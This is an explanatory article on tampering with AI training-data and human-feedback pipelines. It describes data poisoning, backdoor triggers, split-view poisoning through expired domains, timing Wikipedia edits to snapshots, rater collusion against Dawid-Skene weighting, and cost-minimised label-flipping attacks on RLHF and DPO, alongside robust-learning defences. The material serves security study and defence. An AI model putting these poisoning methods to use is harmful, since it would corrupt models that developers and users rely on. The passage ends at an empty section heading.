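# Tampering with Data Collection Channels and Human Feedback Pipelines

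## How training data and human feedback are collected, and what counts as tampering

An AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training program adjusts these numbers until the model's output comes close to the examples it receives. Developers gather the examples from the public web, data vendors, cameras and microphones, people they pay to write or judge answers, and their own customers. A collection channel is the route that data or feedback takes from its source to a training set, including the people, devices, software and storage along the way. Tampering means deliberately altering, inserting, suppressing or replacing data in such a channel. Data poisoning is security researchers' term for tampering with training data to change what the trained model does.

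The first poisoning attacks date to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The taxonomy adds that makers of generative models split data collection, training and deployment among several organisations more than makers of earlier systems did.

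### From raw data to release

A hypothetical household assistant answers typed questions and can follow a repair or a recipe through a phone's camera. Its developer would build it in stages similar to those *Olmo 3* (2025) describes for an open language model: pretraining, two further rounds of training on selected and longer texts, fine-tuning on example answers, then preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

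In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images for that model. OpenAI names two sources of web pages. One is GPTBot, its own crawler (a program that visits pages and copies them). The other is Common Crawl, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as a nonprofit that regularly crawls and archives billions of pages.

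The publisher of an image dataset can provide a list of web addresses instead of the images themselves. The developer then downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put different content there.

The web has too little data for the camera skill. Robot makers face the same shortage, and some companies now supply them with first-person video. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that one supplier, Micro1, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, or about 40 hours per person. They wear head-mounted cameras while cooking or cleaning in private homes. Memories.ai, a startup that recruits gig workers to make similar videos, said in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026)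 that its customers include three frontier AI labs.

After pretraining, a model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to do so by training it on prompts and good answers written by people. OpenAI writes that it and its vendors created data for a wide variety of tasks, some of it with experienced professionals. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data-labelling services and paid contractors.

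Models also write some of the training material. OpenAI used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, along with specialised internal and third-party models, to generate synthetic examples. An attacker can therefore tamper with training data indirectly, by corrupting a model that generates it. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on image generators, in which the attacker corrupts the model that writes captions and the corrupted captions enter the next model's training set.

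### What training does with a preference label

Written examples give the assistant a pattern to copy. To learn which of two passable answers people like better, the developer asks raters to compare them. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. For the household assistant, one finished preference label might look like this:

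| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How do I get limescale out of an electric kettle? |
| Chosen response | Half-fill the kettle with equal parts of white vinegar and water, boil it, and leave it for 30 minutes. Pour it away, rinse well, and boil one kettle of fresh water before making tea. |
| Rejected response | Buy Brand K tablets. Every other descaler, vinegar included, ruins the heating element. |

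Duan and colleagues use the same three parts for pictures: a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected one. These don't record why the rater chose the image or whether a third party paid for the choice.

A reward model learns from a large collection of such records. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score r. Its training minimises the following quantity, averaged over all labels:

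loss = −log σ( r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected) )

Here σ is a function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the vinegar answer scores 2 points above the tablet answer. Then σ gives 0.88, meaning that the reward model predicts the vinegar answer would win 88 comparisons in 100, and the loss on this label is 0.13. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses raises the loss to 2.13. A label changes the difference in scores in proportion to the probability that the reward model had assigned to the opposite choice, which is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the swapped one. In a single training step, the swapped label therefore has about seven times the effect of the correct one, and correct labels outweigh it because there are more of them.

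In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant produces answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A fault in the reward model can therefore affect answers to questions that no rater saw. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as training the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. A corrupted label can do harm with either method.

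Some tasks need no human rater because an automated grader can judge the responses. If the instruction is to reply in exactly fifty words, the grader can be a short program that counts the words, and the developer can use it in place of a reward model. For less clear-cut tasks, some developers use a second AI model as the grader and let it choose between the responses.

Once a model is released, its users become another source of training data. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, chats and coding sessions may go into training if the user gives feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allows it. Customers of the household assistant would give feedback in the same way, and it would help shape the next version.

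Outsiders know these channels mostly by category. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's summary, reports that the summary describes training data only at a high level and that Common Crawl is the only individual dataset it describes.

### Who can reach each channel

| Channel | What it supplies | Who can alter it in the ordinary course | Who can alter it from inside or after a break-in |
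|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Text and pictures for pretraining | Anyone who publishes a page or can post on someone else's | Intruders on a website; staff of the archive or the developer |
| List of web addresses | Mostly pictures with captions | The current owner of each address | Anyone who can edit the list |
| Recording devices | Video and sound | The person who wears the device | Intruders in the device, its app or the storage; the supplier's employees |
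| Paid writers and raters | Example answers, preference labels | The writers and raters | Employees of the labelling company; anyone with a stolen account |
| User ratings | Thumbs, chats, bug reports | Any account holder | Intruders in accounts or in the logging software |
| Automated graders | Scores and AI judgments | Authors of the tests and answer keys | Suppliers of the judging model or of its software packages |

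*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes attacks on pretraining, which an outsider can carry out by placing content on the web, from attacks on later stages, which assume access that an ordinary web user lacks. This distinction holds well for answer keys and rater pools, but much less well for user ratings, which anyone with an account can submit.

Outsiders also differ in how much they know. Open projects such as Olmo reveal their exact sources and share their filtering tools. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) raises the concern that attackers could use this information to get past the filters, but leaves open how much it would help them. The paper also identifies languages with little online text as a weak spot, because a given amount of planted text makes up a larger share of the total.

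Suppliers' employees often see more raw data than the public realizes. Fortune (2026) reported in March that annotators at a Meta subcontractor had reviewed intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. A lawsuit followed, and Meta told Fortune that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them. The dispute is about privacy, and nobody in it alleges that the annotators changed anything, but it shows that a recording can pass through a chain of contractors before it becomes training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) mentions the risk that adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who gather fine-tuning data.

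Someone who breaks into a software package doesn't need a role in that chain. Vassilev and colleagues list control of source code as a separate capability because machine-learning programs rely on third-party libraries, which are often open source.

### Attackers by access, budget and goal

An attacker's access determines which parts of a record they can change. Duan and colleagues compare two attackers. The first inserts complete preference records, including the labels. The second is an ordinary contributor who submits pairs of pictures but must let honest raters choose between them, so the pictures have to look harmless and still mislead the training. Researchers call this second kind of attack clean-label because a human checker would judge every label correct. Duan and colleagues assume that the second attacker knows the reward model's design and can inspect the open-source component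 inside it, while the first needs no such knowledge.

An attacker's budget is the amount of data they can corrupt and the money, accounts or domains this takes. Researchers measure the amount of corrupted data either as a number of records or as a share of the dataset. Five hundred false records make up 5 per cent of a set of 10,000 preference labels, but only 0.000005 per cent of ten billion web pages. Larger training sets are safer if an attack's success depends on the share of corrupted data, but not if it depends on the number of corrupted records. Preference sets are far smaller than pretraining sets because human feedback is expensive, so an attacker has fewer places to insert false records, but each one has more weight.

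The crudest goal is general damage. An attacker who flips labels at random can make the household assistant worse at everything, but its developer will probably notice. An attacker with a narrower goal can plant a targeted falsehood, so that the assistant works well except that it tells people vinegar ruins kettles. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors in deep neural networks to an experiment in which stickers digitally added to stop signs in the training pictures taught a classifier to misread signs that carried them. Early attacks on language models used a meaningless string such as "cf" as the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also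 lists whole sentences and writing styles among the triggers researchers have tried. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, ordinary quality tests can miss a backdoor.

Nearly all of this research deals with data that an attacker adds or changes, and Fendley and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied poisoning by deletion. Deleting data is tampering just as forging it is. For example, a supplier's employee could quietly drop every video in which one make of kettle catches fire, which would leave no false record for a checker to find.

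### Error, disagreement and prompt injection

A channel also delivers plenty of bad data that nobody meant to corrupt. The founder of Objectways, another supplier of household video, told Yang that only about half of the footage he receives is usable. Raters misread questions, and they sincerely disagree when one wants the short answer about the kettle and another wants the chemistry. Tampering occurs when somebody knowingly makes the data into something other than what the developer takes it for. A label is supposed to record the rater's own judgment, so an unusual judgment that she really holds is good data, even if the developer dislikes it.

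Prompt injection differs from data poisoning because it acts on a model in use. Language models receive instructions and the text they process through the same input, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page that an assistant might open. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker controls, which is the training data in poisoning and the documents or pages that a finished system consults in indirect prompt injection. One web page could be used for both attacks. An injected command stops affecting the model once the page is no longer in its input, but poisoned data changes the model's weights, so its effect continues after the page is gone.

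A careless rater who skims the two kettle answers and clicks the wrong one has made an error, even if she does it fifty times a day. If she stops reading and clicks at random to collect her fee, she is tampering, because she knowingly presents noise as her judgment. This is not poisoning, because she doesn't care what the model learns.

A rater who takes money from the maker of Brand K and prefers its tablets whenever they appear is tampering with the feedback. Duan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Baumgartner and colleagues shifted a language model's sentiment toward chosen entities by inserting preference records like hers. A loyal customer of Brand K could have given any one of her labels, so proof of tampering has to come from other evidence, such as a payment or a pattern across hundreds of her choices.

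The artist who alters her own paintings is the hardest case. Suppose she adds a faint pattern to them before she posts them, too weak for visitors to notice, so that an image model trained on them learns a false idea of her subject. Nightshade, a published method for doing this, requires no access to the developer's systems. Although she owns the pictures and broke into nothing, this is still poisoning, because she intends a crawler to collect something other than what it appears to be and intends the model to change as a result. The term describes what happens to the data, and whether she is within her rights is a separate legal question. Painting a large visible signature across each canvas to discourage copying would not be tampering, because it would mislead nobody.

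Classifying a case is easier than establishing that one has occurred. Duan and colleagues corrupted preference data themselves and trained image models on it, so they tested what bad labels do to a model. They state that they assume an adversary has access to a real crowd of raters and cannot verify this assumption. An intrusion report may document that someone got into a supplier's storage without establishing whether any model changed. Four questions therefore need separate evidence: whether people can tamper with these channels, whether tampering changes the models, whether it has happened, and whether developers can undo it.

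## Mathematical results on how much corrupted data can be tolerated

Whether tampering changes a model depends partly on how much bad data its training method can tolerate. Statisticians study this with a contamination model, in which an adversary chooses a share ε of the data, the rest is uncorrupted, and the method must give a good answer whatever the adversary chooses. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also covers errors from careless raters and faulty cameras, as long as the total share of bad data is at most ε.

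Definitions of corruption differ in what the adversary may change. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) lets the adversary arbitrarily replace both examples and labels in a share of the training set. It also gives the learner a separate, clean sample of unlabelled examples, which a developer who gets all their data through one compromised channel would not have. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) gives the learner no clean sample, but its adversary can change only labels, and on fewer than half of the examples.

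### Mean, median and breakdown point

Suppose five honest raters score the vinegar answer 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, and two raters paid by Brand K each give it a 1. The mean falls from 7 to 5.29, but the median, the middle score when all seven are sorted, is still 7.

The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push its result arbitrarily far from the truth. If scores are unbounded, one false score can change the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point approaches zero as the number of scores grows. The median's breakdown point is one half. With four false scores of 1 added to the five honest ones, the median is 6, which at least one honest rater gave. A fifth false score of 1 lowers the median to 3.5.

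A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of scores from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves in one of the false scores and gives 5.6, while dropping two gives 6.67. The developer therefore has to guess beforehand how many bad scores to expect. The median requires no such guess, but when errors follow a bell curve, it needs about 57 per cent more scores than the mean to reach the same precision.

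### Reversing a preference

A preference label is a vote, so there is no middle value to fall back on. Reward models usually treat these votes according to the Bradley-Terry model, from which the σ in their training loss comes:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) ) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

If 70 per cent of honest raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting scores for A and B differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If an adversary supplies a share ε of the labels on this comparison and always votes for B, A's share of the votes becomes 0.7 × (1 − ε), which drops below one half once ε exceeds 2/7, or 28.6 per cent. For example, if 100 honest raters split 70 to 30 in favour of A, adding 40 false votes for B produces a tie at 70 each, and one more puts B ahead.

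The adversary needs this level of corruption only on the comparisons they care about. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons with 140 labels each, 1 per cent of all labels is 1,400. That is enough to put 40 false votes on each of 35 comparisons, bringing about 3.5 per cent of the dataset to the point of reversal. Those 35 could include every comparison that mentions descaler. A developer who knows that 99 per cent of the labels are honest therefore still knows little about the labels on any one topic.

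An intruder who can edit other people's labels needs fewer still, because each edit takes a vote from A and gives it to B. Changing 20 of 100 labels turns 70 to 30 into 50 to 50. The cost also depends on how clear the honest verdict was:

| Honest raters who prefer A | Share of labels needed if the adversary votes through their own accounts | Comparisons reversed with 1% of all labels | Share needed if the adversary edits chosen labels | Comparisons reversed with 1% of all labels |
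|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9.1% | 11% | 5% | 20% |
| 70% | 28.6% | 3.5% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 44.4% | 2.3% | 40% | 2.5% |

These figures assume that every comparison has the same number of labels. In the most unequal case, the adversary writes about something that no honest record mentions, such as a meaningless trigger phrase, and so supplies all of the evidence on it. This helps explain how a fixed number of planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor, however large the training set is.

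### Judging raters by their agreement

Counting every rater equally seems wasteful if some are much better than others. The difficulty is that a developer seldom has the true answers to grade them against. Dawid and Skene addressed this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), with the example of several doctors who assess the same patients when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Their method estimates the answers and the raters' reliability together:

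1. Take the majority answer to each task as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater's answers with it, and work out how often she makes each kind of error.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers settle.

For questions with two equally common answers, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 0 for a rater who guesses at random, 1.39 for one who is right 80 per cent of the time and 2.94 for one who is right 95 per cent of the time.

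Dawid and Skene assume that raters make mistakes independently of one another. If so, raters who often agree are probably accurate, because independent mistakes rarely coincide. But colluders can agree without being accurate. Suppose three honest raters are each right 80 per cent of the time, while two colluders both submit the same set of coin tosses. Over many two-way questions, a majority vote is right 75 per cent of the time. Dawid and Skene's method starts from this vote, and after the first round the estimated reliability is 76 per cent for the honest raters and 74 per cent for the colluders. Because the colluders never contradict each other and the honest raters sometimes do, the gap narrows with each recalculation, and the colluders overtake the honest raters in the third round. The estimates settle at 100 per cent for the colluders and 50 per cent for the honest raters. The method's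 answers are then the colluders' coin tosses, which are right only half the time and so less accurate than the original majority vote.

More patient colluders would do careful work on everything except Brand K. If they are right 95 per cent of the time overall, their two weights add up to 5.9, against 4.2 for the three honest raters, so they outvote the honest raters even when all three prefer vinegar. They would also pass gold questions, unless one was about descaler. One person with several accounts can act as all the colluders.

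A developer can test for independence to some extent. Two honest raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time should agree on 68 per cent of two-way questions, so a pair that agrees on all of them stands out. The test would miss a pair that lies together on only one task in a hundred. Honest raters also make the same mistakes when they follow the same faulty guideline, so shared errors are weak evidence of collusion. The method also assumes that each question has one true answer, so if 70 per cent of raters prefer response A and 30 per cent sincerely prefer response B, the second group will look like bad raters.

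### Redundant sensors

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives a sharper result for physical measurements. It applies to a system whose state is a list of numbers, such as positions and temperatures, that changes over time by a known linear rule. Each of p sensors reports some combination of these numbers. An attacker controls a fixed set of q sensors and can make them report anything.

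Fawzi and colleagues prove that software can recover the state exactly if and only if any two different starting states would produce different uncorrupted readings in more than 2q sensors. Suppose only a camera and a microphone register whether a kettle is boiling. The camera shows steam, but the microphone picks up nothing. Either the kettle is boiling and somebody has silenced the microphone, or it is cold and somebody has faked the picture. Each explanation involves one corrupted sensor and fits the readings perfectly, so software cannot determine which is true. A reading from an uncorrupted thermometer would show whether the kettle is boiling. The same reasoning applies to the labels that an intruder edited from a 70 to 30 split into a tie, because the original split could have been 70 to 30 in either direction.

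A system can therefore tolerate corruption only if it affects fewer than half of the sensors. With five sensors, the maximum is two corrupted ones. Almost all systems, in the mathematical sense, reach the maximum for their number of sensors. Equipment tolerates fewer corrupted sensors if most of its sensors cannot detect some change, as with the camera and microphone above. Taking readings over more time steps can help, because a difference that first appears in one sensor may later appear in others. There is no further gain once the number of time steps equals the number of values in the state.

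The best possible procedure for finding the corrupted sensors looks for the smallest set whose corruption would explain the readings. Fawzi and colleagues note that this is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. They propose a faster substitute that may correct for fewer corrupted sensors. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) restates the limit of one half and looks for extra conditions under which recovery is possible beyond it.

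The theorem covers collusion, which defeats Dawid and Skene's method, because it does not require the corrupted sensors to act independently. It does require a limit on how many sensors are corrupted and a correct equation for the system. It also assumes that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed, which Fawzi and colleagues argue is reasonable because taking over a sensor usually takes longer than estimating the state. But nobody has a correct equation for a stranger's kitchen, and a supplier that gives everyone the same camera has less redundancy than its device count suggests, because one software flaw could expose every unit.

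### The cheapest set of label flips

The Bradley-Terry example treated each comparison separately, but a reward model scores responses by features that many comparisons share, which an attacker can exploit. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculate the smallest number of flipped labels that yields a chosen result. Their attacker is an annotator who can see the labelled dataset and flip labels, but cannot change the prompts or responses.

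In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of n features that a frozen language model computes. Training then depends on the labels only through n totals, one for each feature. To get a total, take the difference in that feature between the two responses of each comparison, multiply it by the probability that the label favours the first response, and add up the results. Two sets of labels with the same totals train the same reward model. When there are far more comparisons than features, a great many sets of labels share the same totals, and the attacker can search among them for the one that differs least from the honest labels. In symbols, they solve

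minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

where θ_O holds the honest label probabilities, θ_A those of an existing attack, ζ the cheaper change and Φ the differences in features. Every probability must also stay between 0 and 1. This is a convex problem, so standard software finds the true minimum. Kusaka and colleagues derive a lower bound on the cost as well, and show that it never falls, and can rise, when a reward model gains features. The cheapest flips need not fall on comparisons about kettles, so a reviewer who checks only those could miss the attack.

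The proof treats each label as a probability that the attacker can set to any value, and assumes that the developer's training finds the exact optimum. In practice, each label picks one answer or the other, and training usually changes the features. Kusaka and colleagues therefore tested the method on language models trained in full with DPO. They started from an earlier attack that flips 5 per cent of labels to make a model's answers longer. Their method needed 20 to 30 per cent fewer flips on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, depending on the model, and 8 to 13 per cent fewer on a dataset of 73,907. It did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820, where the models had more features than there were training examples. The attack with fewer flips was also weaker in some cases. On the largest dataset, it lengthened the smallest model's answers by 27 per cent on average, compared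 with 55 per cent for the original attack.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO directly, for models whose choice between responses depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. The gradient determines how training adjusts the weights, and in these models flipping a given label shifts the gradient by the same amount and in the same direction at every stage of training. The attacker picks a target model and calculates the gradient that the honest labels would produce there. Training will stop at the target if the shifts from the flipped labels cancel this gradient. Finding the right set of flips is NP-hard in general, so the paper offers one algorithm that looks for the fewest flips in small datasets and a greedy algorithm for larger ones.

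Yang and colleagues also prove limits on the attacker. If g is the length of the gradient to be cancelled and β is a DPO setting that scales the effect of each label, an exact attack needs at least g/(2β) label flips. They give further conditions under which no attack with K flips can reach the target, but an attack may be impossible even when these conditions are not met. To use these results, a developer would need to know the target and have the honest labels to calculate g. The results are therefore better suited to testing trusted data against one feared outcome than to checking data already under suspicion.

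In their experiments, Yang and colleagues chose which labels to flip, computed the target model those flips would produce, and tested whether the algorithms could recover the flips. In a sample of 50 real comparisons with seven flips, both algorithms found all seven. Retraining on the recovered flips gave a model about 19 times closer to the target than to the model trained on clean labels. Every test had a working attack built in, so the results don't show how often an attacker could reach their preferred target. Yang and colleagues also cite an analysis by Nika and colleagues of attackers who add new records instead of flipping existing ones. Those attackers need to add a number of records proportional to the size of the dataset.

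### Learning methods with guarantees

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) applies trimming to preference labels. The attacker inspects the whole dataset and then rewrites any share ε of the records, including the responses. The method fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, refits to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then allows for the remaining uncertainty by choosing behaviour that does well even under the least favourable reward model that still fits the data.

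The loss in performance depends on coverage, meaning how thoroughly the honest comparisons sample the features that affect the reward. If the comparisons vary enough in every direction, the loss grows roughly in proportion to ε. Under two weaker conditions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. For ε = 1 per cent, these three rates give 1, 10 and 32 per cent, before multiplying by factors that increase with the number of features and the length of the task. Collecting more data does not remove this loss. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world, a simple artificial environment, and left language models to future work.

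The developer must supply the value of ε. For questions with definite answers, an audit can put an upper limit on it. If trusted staff recheck 1,000 random labels and find none altered, the true share of altered labels is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This hardly works for preferences. Where honest raters split 70 to 30, two of them will disagree 42 per cent of the time, so a mismatch is almost no evidence of tampering. Trimming has the same problem, because the labels that fit worst include those from honest raters with minority views.

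The independence assumption is weaker here than in Dawid and Skene's method because corrupted labels may be coordinated in any way. Honest labels must still be independent and follow one shared reward function. A developer can test whether raters share a reward function by giving many of them the same comparisons, and would often find that they don't, because people want different things from an assistant.

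A count can replace the share. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary flip at most C labels while a model learns over K rounds, with one comparison per round. A false label does most damage where the learner has little other evidence, so their algorithm gives such comparisons less weight, and fixes the weight before the label arrives. They measure regret, the total shortfall against the best possible behaviour, and judge behaviour by its worst outcomes, a share α of all cases. When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, regret grows no faster than

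(d/κ) × √(K/α) + d × C / (κ × α)

up to smaller terms, where d is the number of features and κ measures how strongly labels respond to differences in reward. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning and the second is the price of corruption. With a fixed C, that price becomes negligible per round as K grows, but if the adversary corrupts a constant share of the rounds it never fades. A developer who cares about the worst 5 per cent of cases instead of the average pays 20 times as much for corruption, and about 4.5 times as much for ordinary learning.

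Ni and Lai simulated four attacks, and in each one their algorithm had lower regret than a version without the weights. The algorithm must be given an upper limit on C in advance. A developer could limit each account's contribution to C by capping the number of labels it may submit, but would still have to guess how many accounts the adversary holds. As before, the honest labels must follow a single linear reward function, with fresh randomness in every round.

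Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that each of k raters has their own reward function, rather than sharing one, and may misreport it to pull the model their way. Under one existing method, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the model almost worthless to the group by overstating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. Their proof adapts a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

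Their remedy again uses the median. It fits a separate reward model to each rater, takes the median of each weight across raters, and then chooses cautiously within the margin of error. This leaves only a small incentive to lie, and the result approaches the best one as raters and labels increase, provided that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. One term in the error bound is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of labels per rater, so with ten times as many raters, each must supply a hundred times as many labels to keep that term the same. The median also gives every account one vote on each weight, so the bound applies to real people only if the developer can establish that the k accounts belong to k different people.

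## Measurements of how much web-collected data outsiders can alter

The calculations above take the corrupted share ε as given. Researchers have tried to measure how large ε could be for data collected from the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023, published at a security conference in 2024), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked how an attacker without special access could get chosen material into a training set. Their results and most later ones concern opportunity (how much an outsider could alter) and supply (how much altered material crawlers collect). There is far less evidence that any model changed as a result.

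### Expired addresses in image datasets

Maintainers of large image datasets often publish lists of web addresses instead of pictures because storage is expensive and many pictures are private or under copyright. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the picture at a listed address after the maintainer has seen it, so a developer who later uses the list downloads a different one. The attacker can do this by registering a domain name whose owner has stopped paying for it, which gives them control of every listed address under that domain, though they can't edit the list or its captions.

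Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets. Three contain faces, mostly of celebrities, and seven pair pictures with captions. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, all found no record of it. It was buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale, and they left out names held by squatters. They then calculated how much of each dataset a buyer could control for $1,000, starting with the domains that held the most pictures per dollar. These are five of the ten:

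| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

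Older datasets tend to contain more expired web addresses, but new ones contain some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its data. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01 per cent of any of the ten datasets cost less than $60 a year, which for LAION-400M is about 41,000 pictures.

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the visitors. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 per cent of the pictures they controlled, across all six domains, and at least half of its requests to those domains were for pictures in the dataset. By this strict count, more than 800 downloads in six months could have been poisoned.

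The researchers did not serve poisoned pictures from the domains they controlled. Their servers answered every picture request with a "not found" error, and a page on each domain explained the study and offered to return the name to its former owner. To test the effect on a model, they swapped pictures only in their own copy of LAION-400M. Swapping 1,000 pictures per target (0.00025 per cent of the dataset) made the model misidentify a chosen image in 60 per cent of cases. In a second test, an image generator's safety filter flagged 90 per cent of the chosen harmless images as unsafe.

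Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this by searching for domains that had both a new owner and different pictures. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, which a squatter was using to show advertisements. They checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious, but their last download for that comparison was in August 2022.

The domain count does not appear to have been repeated in 2025 or 2026, so its prices and percentages may be out of date. The later dataset CommonPool also consists of web addresses, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B-en, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Its developers reissued it in August 2024 without the links to such material that they had identified. Maintainers can therefore remove harmful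 entries after publishing a list, but only those that somebody has found.

### Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot

In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker needs to control a page for only a few minutes. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train models on snapshots of Wikipedia that its operator, Wikimedia, makes on fixed dates. If a false edit is in place when Wikimedia copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer corrects the live page a minute later. Wikimedia copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict most copying times to within about half an hour.

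A malicious edit to Wikipedia enters a snapshot only if it is made before the article is copied and a volunteer doesn't undo it first. From 18 months of edit histories, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5 per cent of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. The estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied.

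The researchers made no edits, so the estimate is less direct than the count of domains for sale. It is conservative about timing, because it counts an edit as too late whenever the article might already have been copied. But it does not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive accounts, which Carlini and colleagues say would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5 per cent.

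### Hashes, delays and their costs

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. If the list of addresses includes a hash of each original picture, the downloading program can discard every picture that no longer matches. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards pictures that their owners have merely resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Checking hashes would have discarded 62 per cent of the pictures still available. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can make a different picture that passes the check.

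After Carlini and colleagues warned them, maintainers added hashes to six of the ten datasets: both Conceptual Captions sets, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. LAION-400M's maintainers made its hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. FaceScrub and another face dataset, PubFig, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes.

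Snapshots need a different defence. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker would no longer know when to edit. If volunteers take Δ hours to catch a bad edit and the copying takes T hours, the protected share is roughly

1 − Δ/T

With Carlini and colleagues' average of 2.5 hours for Δ and a full day for T, this is about 90 per cent. Alternatively, Wikimedia could delay each snapshot and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so a day's delay would leave a fifth as many bad edits in the snapshot. Attackers could still choose articles with little activity, make changes too subtle for moderators to notice, or use Sybil accounts to restore an edit after each correction. Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues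 do not report any change to its snapshots.

### Comments on other people's pages

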